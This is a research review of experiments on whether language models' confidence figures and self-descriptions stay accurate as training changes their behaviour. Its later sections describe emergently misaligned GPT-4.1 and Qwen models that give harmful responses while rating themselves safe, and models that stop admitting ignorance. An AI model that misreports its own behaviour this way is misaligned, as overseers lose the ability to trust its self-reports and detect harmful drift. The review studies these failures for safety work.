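| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
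| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

I inferred the last column from the accuracy and ECE that Damani and colleagues report. If a model is never underconfident, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. The Brier score supports the inference for the trained Qwen2.5-7B. A model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate. The trained model's error rates were 37.0% on HotpotQA and 46.1% on the unfamiliar tasks, and its Brier scores were 0.37 and 0.46.

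This model's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because accuracy rose by 23 points. The ECE alone is therefore a misleading measure of its self-knowledge, since its stated confidence became less informative. Once a model states 100% for nearly everything, its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

However, the untrained model's confidence was already a poor guide to its accuracy. Across the seven tests, its accuracy ranged from 13.5% to 88.6%, but its inferred confidence ranged only from about 89% to 96%. In one published example, both models were asked who had won an oceanography award in 2018. The untrained model named the wrong person with 95% confidence, and the trained model named a different wrong person with 100% confidence. On the unfamiliar tasks, the ECE was already 0.40 before training, and training added 0.06.

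Even this 0.06 may not come from training, because the researchers asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They asked the untrained model to analyse its confidence as part of its reasoning, but asked the trained model only to give a number at the end. When they asked the trained model to write an analysis of its uncertainty first, its ECE on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39, slightly below the untrained model's 0.40. Changing the prompt therefore had at least as large an effect as the training appeared to have. The training may still have done harm, because the longer analysis might have improved the untrained model's reports too.

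The other two models show little sign of worse calibration on unfamiliar tasks. Their inferred confidence rose by three or four points, but their accuracy also rose by about three. A model that gets more answers right should become more confident, so the rise in confidence might be appropriate.

In a separate run, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Its ECE on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.49, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. Accuracy and ECE now add up to slightly more than 1, so at least some of its answers must have been underconfident, and we can't infer its average confidence in the same way.

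### Confidence stated in training but not rewarded

During training, Tan and colleagues had their models write reasoning, an answer, an analysis of uncertainty and then their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. They compared eight rewards, none of which gave the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. One reward did not depend on the confidence figure. The other seven penalised errors in it to different degrees, some penalising overconfidence more heavily and others underconfidence.

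A reward that ignores the confidence figure is the same whatever figure the model gives, so Tan and colleagues classify it as biased towards neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. The cancellation derived above leads to the same expectation. Yet on a mathematics dataset, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was most overconfident after training with this reward. The researchers found similar trends on other datasets and with other models, except for Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, where many of its responses broke the required format.

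This result doesn't contradict the derivation, because a reward with no bias leaves an existing bias in place. If the models were overconfident at the start, as Damani and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B to be, the rewards that penalise miscalibration would lower their confidence, and the reward for correctness would leave it high. The model trained on correctness would then be the most overconfident of the eight even if training had not raised its confidence.

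The results from a reward with a very weak penalty, which Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-1000, fit this explanation. Under this reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses about 0.013 in average reward by stating 95%, compared with 0.12 under the Brier-based reward. The model trained with the weak penalty was slightly less overconfident than the one trained on correctness alone, while the model trained with the Brier-based reward was well calibrated. If every run starts with the same overconfidence, a weaker penalty should leave more of it. However, spillover that raised confidence in every run would produce the same ordering, because a strong penalty would correct that increase too.

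The training prompt could also have affected the confidence figures. Qwen 2.5's prompt stated that higher confidence would raise its score when it was right and lower it when it was wrong. This was untrue for the reward that ignored confidence, so the model had an instruction to report its confidence carefully but no feedback on it.

Qwen 2.5 also earned a one-point bonus for writing any valid confidence figure, the same as for a right answer. Although the bonus was equal for every valid figure, it could still favour the most common one. Suppose the model writes "95" half the time, "60" 30% of the time, and something invalid 20% of the time. Under the softmax rule described earlier for answers, the score for "95" rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the score for "60" in proportion to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so "95" increases its lead. This effect stops once every report is valid, and it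 was probably small here because the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on about a thousand of its own correctly formatted responses.

### When unrewarded reports improve

Fan and colleagues found that training on correctness alone improved the reports. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on either mathematics or programming problems, then tested it on both. They prompted the model for a solution, an analysis of its possible errors and a confidence figure. The results are averages over three runs, and the last column is again based on the assumption that the model is never underconfident.

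| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Programming | Mathematics | 43.9% → 56.4% | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.64 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Programming | Programming | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.76 |
| Mathematics | Programming | 45.5% → 49.5% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.81 |

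On mathematics, calibration improved almost entirely because accuracy rose toward confidence, which stayed near 91%, as we would expect if the reward put no pressure on the report. On programming, the inferred confidence fell, though the expected calibration error varied a lot between runs. Neither result suggests that rewarding correctness always raises stated confidence.

Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain why AUROC improved, because raising accuracy doesn't by itself help the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Spillover may have helped, if the weights that make the model better at solving problems also make it better at finding flaws in its solutions. Alternatively, the mistakes that remain after training may be easier for the model to detect. Accuracy rose by as much as 27 points, so the trained model is judging a very different set of answers.

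Fan and colleagues also ran the mathematics experiment once on smaller versions of Qwen3. Inferred confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.89 to 0.88 in the 4-billion-parameter model. The AUROC improved in both. So the direction of the change in confidence isn't consistent even within one model family.

Damani and colleagues found the largest rise in confidence in a model that had only been pretrained and that stated its confidence immediately after its answer. Fan and colleagues used a model that had already been trained beyond pretraining, and it wrote an analysis before stating its confidence. Either difference could explain why the results disagree. When Damani and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-8B model on unfamiliar tasks, its ECE hardly changed.

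### Weighing spillover against the alternatives

Most of the overconfidence in these experiments was there before the training on correctness began. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence then rose from about 0.93 to 1.00, and the model lost what little ability it had to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference in prompts could explain both changes. If training caused them, it could have done so through spillover or forgetting.

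The rise in confidence could be spillover from confident answers, but forgetting could also explain it. A model that had forgotten how to judge its answers would still have to write some number. It might default to 100, the highest number in the prompt, and its errors would then all be in the same direction. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar default in Qwen3-235B, which usually guessed "apple" when it detected an injected thought but couldn't identify it.

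The counterfactual test described earlier, which varies the reward, is more informative. Damani and colleagues ran a rough version of it as a baseline for their method. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward also didn't depend on the model's stated confidence. At evaluation, they told the model not to abstain and measured the confidence it stated.

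| Reward in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, with credit for abstaining | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The two trained models were almost equally accurate, but the one that earned credit for abstaining gave more informative confidence figures. On HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone. Forgetting alone should have done similar damage under both rewards, but rewarding only correctness appears to have made the figures worse than the untrained model's, while giving credit for abstaining appears to have made them better.

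This is the best evidence for spillover in these experiments, but the instruction never to abstain may have affected the figures, and nobody checked whether the two rewards moved the model equally far from its starting point. Saying "I don't know" is also a self-report, so the comparison is better evidence that pressure can spread from one kind of self-report to another than that it can spread from ordinary answers to self-reports.

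Another of Damani and colleagues' results shows that spillover can look like forgetting. After a short stage of SFT, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, rewarding calibration as well as correctness. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for a copy that had skipped the SFT stage. The researchers at first suspected catastrophic forgetting. When they read the responses, they found that the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Every problem in its training had a numerical answer, so the rewards had taught it to answer with numbers, and it kept doing so on other tasks. A short warning in the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the ability that seemed lost was still there.

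In all these experiments, the models could still read their answers when they gave their confidence figures, so decisive reasoning could have raised the figures even if spillover through shared weights was weak. In one example, Damani and colleagues asked for an actor's nationality after removing the passages that would have helped. The untrained model noted that the text didn't give his nationality, guessed that he was Italian and put its confidence at 80%. The model trained on correctness asserted that he was American. He was actually a Lithuanian-born Frenchman. A model that reads its own unqualified assertion has less reason to report doubt than one that has written down what it doesn't know. A separate conversation wouldn't include the assertion, so these experiments may overstate how much training on answers would change the reports people elicit there.

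## When training changes a model's behaviour, does its self-description follow?

In the experiments on stated confidence, training mainly changed how often a model was right. Continual learning can also change what a model prefers and how it treats people, and its self-description must then change to stay accurate. To test whether it does, researchers have trained a model to behave differently, without training its self-reports, and then asked it about the new behaviour.

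### Predicting an answer that has changed

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested this on a copy of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict features of its own responses, such as the second letter. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, none of which asked GPT-4o about itself. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's responses to other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict how it would respond to those.

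The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The predictions had therefore followed the change in behaviour, but not very accurately, since about 43% matched neither the new behaviour nor the old. Before the change, the model had predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time. The drop to 35.4% might mean that the fine-tuning weakened this skill, but the later test used only prompts on which the behaviour had changed, and behaviour on those prompts may be harder to predict.

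Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer, then reporting the feature it was asked about. If so, any change in its answers carries over to its self-description without a separate update. This would also explain why the same models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't work out a whole review before producing its first word.

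Simple association might also explain some of the match between a model's behaviour and its self-description. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use an arbitrary word, from a list of 50, as the first or second word of its response. The model then became better at answering questions like "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. They explain that the model had learned to link a question with a word, so it produced that word even when the question was embedded in a question about its own response. Such a link can't fully explain the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o had to name a feature of its response rather than give the response itself, and the prompts were outside the fine-tuning data.

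In both experiments, the model could see the relevant prompt. But people who want to know whether a deployed model has changed will usually ask about a general tendency, which gives the model no single answer to simulate.

### Tendencies that the model can name

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked models about their general tendencies. According to Bozoukov and colleagues, Betley's team trained models to write insecure code or to play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, besides the risk-taking models mentioned earlier. These models too could often describe what they had learned.

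Bozoukov and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce such a description. A LoRA leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product BA of two much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the smallest possible, B is a single column and A a single row, so for an input x the adapter adds (Ax)B to the layer's output. Because Ax is a number, the adapter always moves the activations along the same line, and the input determines only how far and in which direction. The researchers put one such adapter in one layer, and also tried adding a fixed vector to the activations without an adapter.

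| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One rank-1 adapter in the best layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One fixed vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and with one in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of the model's answers counted as self-aware.

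These results suggest why a model's self-description can change at the same time as its behaviour. A push in the direction of "risk" makes the model choose the risky lottery, and it also makes the word "risk" more likely when the model is asked what it prefers. Because one change produces both effects, the self-description doesn't lag behind the behaviour, and the model needn't have observed its own choices to answer correctly.

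The questions made this easier by naming the possible answers, as in "Do you write secure or insecure code?" *Introspection Adapters* used open questions, such as whether the model had unusual characteristics that it showed only for certain prompts. Fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described their trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. Many of those behaviours were also harder to sum up in a word, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. A model's self-description seems to follow most readily when the model already has a word for the new behaviour and the question mentions that word.

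### Choices that improve before the reports do

The most detailed evidence of a delay comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who extended a task from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The task teaches a model preferences that it couldn't guess from common sense.

The model chooses between two products on behalf of an invented or famous character. For each character, the researchers randomly draw five hidden weights between −100 and 100, one for each product attribute. They score a product by rescaling each attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplying it by its weight, and adding up the results. During training, the model is rewarded for choosing the higher-scoring product but is never shown the weights.

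Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing a washing machine and cares only about noise and price. He gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of 50, so he likes expensive machines. A machine with a noise level of 0.2 and a price of 0.4 scores −20 + 20 = 0. One with a noise level of 0.6 and a price of 0.9 scores −60 + 45 = −15. The model should choose the quieter, cheaper machine here, but it has to learn from many such choices that Samsa prefers higher prices.

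Atkinson and colleagues then compare three sets of weights for each character: the hidden weights, the weights that best fit 16 of the model's choices (inferred by logistic regression), and the weights the model reports. To get the reported weights, they ask the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each attribute, and average 24 answers. Decision performance is the correlation between the hidden and inferred weights. Faithfulness is the correlation between the inferred and reported weights, so it can be high even if the model learned the wrong preferences, as long as it reports the preferences it acts on.

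Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest Qwen3 model showed some faithfulness. Atkinson and colleagues think this is because the models used common sense both to choose and to report on their choices, so they preferred quiet, cheap machines and reported that they did. Fine-tuning then changed the choices, and decision performance reached about 0.9 in models of every size. But faithfulness fell early in training and began to recover only in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

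After some tuning of the training settings, the 32-billion-parameter model showed the delay described earlier. We can check whether its scores could occur if its reports hadn't changed. Because the hidden weights are random, a common-sense report is unrelated to them on average. Such a report can correlate with the model's choices only through the part of those choices that the hidden weights don't explain. If decision performance is ρ, that correlation is at most about √(1 − ρ²).

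| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness | Highest faithfulness possible with unchanged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 | about 0.57 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 | about 0.39 |

So at 1,000 steps the model might still have been reporting only common sense, which would make its reports stale. By 3,000 steps, the reports must contain something the model learned in training. Atkinson and colleagues don't give the correlation between the early reports and the model's original choices, which would have tested more directly whether those reports were stale.

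The recovery may be unusual, because the researchers selected for a model whose reports improved. They tried 15 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. They also tried 15 combinations on Google's Gemma-4 models and found no delay in any run. In some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model, choices and reports improved together, with decision performance of at least 0.9 and faithfulness of at least 0.8. In all the other runs where the choices were good, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. More training doesn't always make the reports catch up, and for Gemma the outcome seems to depend on the settings.

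The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models are harder to explain because their faithfulness ended up below zero. Reports that had stayed the same should score about zero on average against random preferences. A clearly negative score suggests that training moved the reports in the wrong direction. Pressure or forgetting could cause that kind of damage, which is more than a delay in the reports catching up with behaviour.

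In the main experiment, the model had to report its weights immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. Perhaps the model could imagine a few choices and infer its preferences from them. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model whose immediate reports lag behind its behaviour can still report accurately if it reasons first.

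### Where the model stores a preference

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the part of the network that puts a preference into words takes its input from around the middle of the stack, it would have no access to a preference stored after that point, even though that preference could still improve the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues propose that training initially stores a new preference in these later layers, and that the model's reports become accurate once the preference has moved to earlier ones.

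They first removed the adapter from one layer after another in the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers. The version from later in training lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version from 1,000 steps, as the proposal predicts.

A stronger test restricted which layers could learn the preference. Training all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had not produced accurate reports. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate, and decision performance still reached at least 0.75. Training fewer weights does not by itself explain the improvement, because training only the later layers did not produce accurate reports either. Faithfulness was about zero when they froze the first 20 or more layers, and negative when they froze just the first 5, 10 or 15.

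That may help explain the smaller models' negative scores, although Atkinson and colleagues only speculate that unfaithful representations in later layers are responsible. The training checks only the final choice. If an early layer represents a preference wrongly and a later layer corrects it, the model loses no reward, but a report based on the early layer will be wrong.

For their last test, they trained two small adapters for each of several new characters, using the same data for 24 steps. One was trained on top of the model from 1,000 steps and the other on the model from 3,000. They estimated which parts of each adapter mattered most for choosing and which for reporting. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both models, while choices relied most on layer 49 in the earlier model and layer 38 in the later one. The overlap between the parts used for the two tasks, measured as a cosine similarity,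 averaged 0.08 in the earlier model and 0.34 in the later one.

On the later model, at least 32 adapters scored above 0.9 for faithfulness after 24 steps, while adapters with the same characters and data on the earlier model scored below 0.3. The researchers selected pairs with this contrast, so we don't know how often it occurs, but it shows that a model can sometimes report a new preference without a long delay. In continual learning, a model that has already learned to store such preferences in accessible layers may be able to report the next one almost immediately.

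The setting is still far from a model describing its own character, because the preferences are simple sums of five numbers and the model acts as someone else both when it makes choices and when it reports its weights. It could be learning facts about a character such as Gregor Samsa and using them for both tasks. The overlap measure also separates groups of models much better than it separates individual cases. Among 100 characters in the 1,000-step model, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness was only 0.20.

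### Training that suppresses the description itself

Training can make a model's self-report wrong by making the words the report needs less likely. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The SFT version trained the model on its own recipes, in which a program had replaced these ingredients with substitutes. The GRPO version rewarded the model for the share of the five ingredients that a recipe left out. Neither version trained the model to describe what it was avoiding.

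| Measure | Original | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model avoids all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Ingredients it says it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it says a chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The model learned to avoid the ingredients but became less likely to say so. It seems to have learned to avoid the words in general, since it also left out the five ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use (last row), although no training example was about chefs. This may explain the drop in self-reports, because a model can't report that it avoids garlic without writing "garlic", which it was trained not to do. This spillover was stronger under GRPO, where the reward depended only on the absence of those ingredients.

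The original model used at least one of the five ingredients in nearly every dish, so it had no constraint to report, and its score of 0.48 doesn't measure accurate self-knowledge. Agarwal therefore goes too far in concluding that training removed an existing ability to report constraints. The low scores after training are better evidence about self-knowledge, because by then the model did avoid the ingredients but still named almost none of them. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the 900 training recipes left the SFT score at 0.16.

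Agarwal also reports that the model could predict which ingredients it would use with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. The 87.8% may not describe the trained behaviour at all, because the model left out garlic only 19% of the time in the data behind those figures. A model that avoids all five ingredients in about nine dishes out of ten would leave out garlic far more often. If the figure did describe the trained behaviour, it would imply that the model knew what it would do and failed only to list what it avoided.

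### When self-ratings recover faster than behaviour

Researchers deliberately trained the behaviours discussed so far. In continual learning, many changes will be side effects, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* points out that earlier work on training models to report their changes mostly ignored these. Emergent misalignment is a useful test case. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make a model give harmful responses on many unrelated subjects.

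Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to reverse the damage by fine-tuning them again on correct answers or secure code. Including the three original models, this made 15 versions.

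The researchers gave each version 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They collected ten responses to each prompt, had another model rate them, and kept only the most harmful. They also asked each version in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful, for instance by having it choose a label or give a number. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning more harmful. Across the 15 versions, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79.

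| Model and data | Measured harm: original → misaligned → realigned | Self-rated harm: original → misaligned → realigned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
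| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

After the bad training, every model was more harmful and rated itself as more harmful. Much of the correlation of 0.79 comes from this contrast between the original models and the rest. Among the six realigned versions, the averages in the table give a rank correlation of only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

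The realigned trivia models are the most worrying. Their average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harm only fell from 0.71 to 0.43. Because the two scales differ, 0.14 and 0.43 alone don't show that the models underrated their own harmfulness. It is fairer to compare how much of its earlier rise each score lost, which was 80% for the self-rating and 44% for measured harm. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 56% and 15%. These smaller models described themselves in much more reassuring terms, although their worst responses had hardly improved.

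Keeping the worst of ten responses may exaggerate this gap. If realignment cut the chance of a harmful response from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one of ten responses is harmful would fall only from 97% to 65%. A self-rating that fell by two thirds would match the model's typical behaviour but look far too optimistic beside the worst-of-ten score. Vaugrante and colleagues don't report the average response, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

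A simpler explanation could also account for the large changes in self-ratings. The bad trivia data taught the models to answer questions wrongly. For an ordinary assistant, "harmful" is the wrong answer when asked whether it is harmless or harmful, so a model trained on this data might give that answer without any knowledge of its new behaviour. Training on correct answers would then bring back "harmless", whether or not the harmful behaviour had gone. The insecure-code models were not trained to answer factual questions wrongly, and their self-ratings were less orderly. For GPT-4.1 mini, the self-rating rose slightly during realignment even as the measured harm fell. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by asking the trivia models about other facts that ordinary assistants get right about themselves, such as which company made them.

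After realignment, the trivia models' self-reports returned most of the way to those of the original model, although their behaviour did not. Whatever the cause, this differs from the delay that Atkinson and colleagues found. With that kind of delay, the models would have kept describing themselves as they were just before realignment, when they were most harmful.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

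A follow-up shows that models don't always rate themselves as more harmful when they behave more harmfully. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of a safe AI system or a harmful one, and measured how often it gave at least one harmful response in ten attempts at the same prompt.

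The models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the harmful description 96% to 100% of the time. This description was accurate, since they gave harmful responses to 87% to 93% of prompts. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the safe description, though they gave harmful responses to 65%, 97% and 92% of prompts respectively. Weckauff and colleagues call these last three "inverted" models.

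The inverted models also failed to recognise responses they had written. The researchers showed each model one of its own responses beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model chose 97% of its harmless responses but only 14% of its harmful ones. The financial-advice model chose 99% of its harmful responses and tended to reject its harmless ones. So neither kind of model was good at recognising its own writing. Each seems to have chosen the response that fitted its self-description, which was about right for the financial-advice model and badly wrong for the insecure-code model. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split across the six datasets, though less sharply.

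An inverted model is the clearest example of an outdated self-description. The original Qwen accurately described itself as safe, and the inverted model gave nearly the same description when it was no longer true. But when Weckauff and colleagues asked the inverted models to rate themselves on a scale from aligned to misaligned, their scores were between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original. A monitor that compared these ratings over time would have detected a change, but one that only asked the models to choose between two descriptions would have missed it.

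Weckauff and colleagues found some evidence that the inverted models store their behaviour and their self-image separately. In the activations, the direction that distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones was almost at right angles to the direction that distinguishes bad self-ratings from good ones. The same was true of the models that described themselves correctly, so the separation can't explain why behaviour and self-description diverged after training on legal advice and not after training on medical advice. It may only make the divergence possible. The researchers don't know which property of the data matters.

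The type of question probably matters too. In experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues, a closely related Qwen model trained on insecure code gave self-aware answers 85% of the time when asked about its code. The self-descriptions in the later experiment covered subjects such as stereotypes and harmful advice. A model might update a narrow self-description that closely matches its training and keep a broad one that no longer fits. If so, asking a coding model whether its code has become less secure would be more informative than asking whether it is still a safe assistant.

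### Why a lag is neither forgetting nor pressure

Models' self-reports followed behaviour quickly when the model could work out its answer from the prompt, or when one change shifted both the behaviour and the use of a familiar word in the same direction. Reports lagged when training stored a preference where the part of the network that produces reports couldn't access it. They stayed out of date when the behaviour spread to new subjects but the model's general view of itself didn't change to match. A mismatch between report and behaviour doesn't by itself show that training damaged the report.

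To see this, we can split the change in error into two parts. Let b be the behaviour and r the report before training, and b′ and r′ the same quantities afterwards. If the error is the distance between report and behaviour, then

|r′ − b′| − |r − b| = (|r − b′| − |r − b|) + (|r′ − b′| − |r − b′|).

The first bracket is the error caused by the behaviour changing while the self-report stays the same. The second is the effect of any change in the self-report. Suppose a model takes the risky option 20% of the time and reports that rate, and training then raises the rate to 80%.

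| Report after training | Error from the change in behaviour | Effect of the change in the report | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%: up to date | +60 | −60 | 0 |
| 50%: lagging | +60 | −30 | 30 |
| 20%: stale | +60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5%: distorted | +60 | +15 | 75 |

Forgetting and objective pressure both change the report, so when they do harm, the second part is positive. In a lagging or stale report, that part is negative or zero, and the problem is that the model learned a new behaviour without learning to describe it. In the recipe-writing model and the small Qwen3 models with negative faithfulness, by contrast, training seems to have changed the reports themselves.

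The remedies for forgetting and pressure would therefore not fix a stale report. Protecting the weights that produce the report would preserve the outdated figure of 20%, and a developer can't remove an incentive to misreport when there isn't one. The developer has to update the description. One way is to train the model on a record of its own behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar found that this can change the behaviour again. Another is to train only the layers that the reporting part of the network can read, which worked for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on an artificial task. Nobody has yet tried this second method on a model whose behaviour is drifting as a side effect of other training.

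## Is the self-knowledge gone, or does the model only fail to state it?

A model that stops reporting something about itself may have lost the information, or may still have it but no longer express it. Suppose a model gives one internal score to answering and another to "I don't know", and replies with whichever is higher. At first, "I don't know" is 2 points behind on questions the model can answer and 2 points ahead on questions it can't. If training lowers the score for "I don't know" by 3 points on every question, the model will answer everything, but the 4-point difference between the two kinds of question remains. If training instead leaves "I don't know" 1 point behind on every question, the replies will look the same, but that difference is gone.

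Objective pressure and forgetting could each erase self-knowledge or only stop the model from stating it. Evidence that a report is recoverable therefore doesn't show which of them caused the problem, but it does affect what a developer can do about it.

### Facts that seem forgotten

Researchers have studied this problem most carefully with ordinary facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Even a copy from the end of the new training recovered to 96% accuracy on the other half, so the model must have kept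 nearly all of those facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used the same kind of test on methods meant to delete knowledge. Retraining on some of the deleted facts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on other deleted facts that can't be guessed from the first ones. They explain that fast relearning is weaker evidence on its own because we don't know how fast a model would relearn the information if it were gone.

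Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed how training can hide facts. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, with each group's cities, employers and other details drawn from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without any retraining on that group, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift towards answers from the second list that was common to all the old facts. When the researchers subtracted this shift from the model's scores, only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact.

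They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The shift reversed during training only when the new facts were arbitrary. When a product's type gave a clue to its manufacturer, the shift kept helping the model with the new facts, and the old facts stayed hidden.

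The hidden facts here look more like a result of objective pressure than of incidental forgetting, since the change that hid them also lowered the loss on the new data. The slow decline is closer to incidental forgetting. The same training run could damage a self-report in both ways.

### A model that stops admitting ignorance

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages only the expression of self-knowledge. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the model was much less likely to state that it couldn't answer a question. They give three pieces of evidence that it could still recognise such questions.

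On FalseQA, a set of questions some of which contain a false premise, the fine-tuned model's honesty largely returned after 60 gradient steps of training on examples that included "I don't know" replies. Linear probes on the fine-tuned model's activations also distinguished FalseQA's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones well. Probes trained on the original model's activations worked on the fine-tuned model too, so the signal distinguishing the two kinds of question had kept much the same form.

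Finally, Shi and colleagues repaired the model by restoring some of its neurons. For each neuron, they measured how sensitive the loss on honesty examples (h) and the loss on the new task (t) were to its weights, and they set its priority to h ln(h/t). A neuron with h = 4 and t = 1 has a priority of about 5.5, while one with h = t = 4 has a priority of zero. They returned the top half of the neurons by priority to their original values in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had changed the high-priority neurons most. They then adjusted those neurons so that each layer's output on 128 honesty examples stayed close to the original model's.

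The repair changed about 20% of the weights and barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, from 30.65% to 30.3%. Shi and colleagues report that it recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty, but they don't define that figure, and their main tables don't include scores from before fine-tuning. The average score across five honesty tests and two fine-tuning datasets rose by about a third, from 54.6 to 72.9, so the 33.25% may be the improvement over the fine-tuned model's score rather than the share of lost honesty recovered.

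Restoring neurons also can't show that the information had survived, because copying back their old weights would have restored it even if fine-tuning had erased it. The choice of neurons accounted for only part of the gain from Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration. Restoring randomly chosen neurons and then making the same adjustment raised the average score after HotpotQA training from 52.0 to 65.4, compared with 72.8 for the selected neurons.

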